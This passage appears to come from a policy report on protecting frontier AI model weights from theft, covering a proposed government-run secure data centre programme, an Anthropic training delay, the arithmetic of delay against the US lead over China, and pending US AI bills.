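Nevo cites that point about harm to others as one of two reasons for government action, along with the competitive disadvantage of acting alone. He proposes a two-to-three-year national programme in which the White House would coordinate the defence, commerce and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

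Small pilot facilities would come first, followed by full-scale data centres that the government would own and run with private partners, much as it does with its national laboratories. Every three months, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using real zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Commercial testers can't imitate a state this well, so these exercises would give much better evidence than an inspection of controls about whether an SL4 or SL5 system works.

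The government could also help with vetting and with sharing intelligence about planned attacks, which private companies can't do alone. The main drawback is that developers would depend on the state for the buildings that house their most valuable models. Some would fear political interference, and their foreign customers might too. A programme this large could easily take longer than three years.

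Official work so far is much more modest. In July, the American standards agency NIST (2026) held a workshop on AI data centre security that included a talk by a RAND researcher on a standard for SL3. NIST's draft guidance is voluntary for private companies, although the law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that regulators have often expected companies to follow NIST's security publications. IFP wants the government to write guidelines for SL4 and SL5 and test them in a government facility.

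### Slowing development until security is ready

If a developer can't put protection in place sooner, it could delay the model. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

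The six-week delay shows that a leading company will hold back a major training run partly for security, which many people doubted. Six weeks is enough to fix known weaknesses or cut the number of people who can reach the weights, but building SL5 would take about 17 to 26 times as long.

Amodei opposes stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from the technology. IFP's figures give an idea of how much delay the first concern allows. It puts the American lead over China at about eight months. If Chinese developers keep working, each month of delay costs the United States a month of that lead, while a theft could cost it all eight. Suppose that a delay would prevent a theft that otherwise had a 59 per cent chance of happening. On this measure alone, the delay is worth at most

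0.59 × 8 ≈ 4.7 months

Even if theft were certain, it would justify a delay of no more than eight months. A two-year delay would need another justification, such as the risk that someone uses the stolen model to cause a catastrophe. The limit also depends on the size of the lead. IFP thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could, at best, extend the lead to more than two years, which would leave far more time to build SL5.

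A developer can keep using its chips during a delay. IFP proposes moving staff and computing power from the most dangerous automated research to safety work or serving customers. A developer could postpone the training run most likely to cross the threshold and keep earning money from its existing models. This makes a delay cheaper for the company, but foreign competitors could still catch up.

If several companies have to slow down together, they will probably need the government to require it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international efforts to make this possible. Amodei's outline for a federal law includes speed limits on AI that improves itself, risk assessments, testing, and outside evaluators with access like an employee's, but weight security is not one of its five headings. He says the White House Accord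 on Super Intelligence backs similar steps across the industry, including such evaluators. Evaluators inside a company could establish much sooner that a model had crossed a threshold, but the company would still need somewhere secure to keep the model.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A law with only this requirement would be as vague as existing laws.

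By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A check just before release comes too late to prevent theft during training, and a model that fails to get approval still needs protection, perhaps more than one that passes.

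The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, could allow earlier action. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could give security teams time to catch up. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, about a year after the date the AI Futures Project forecasts for automated research.
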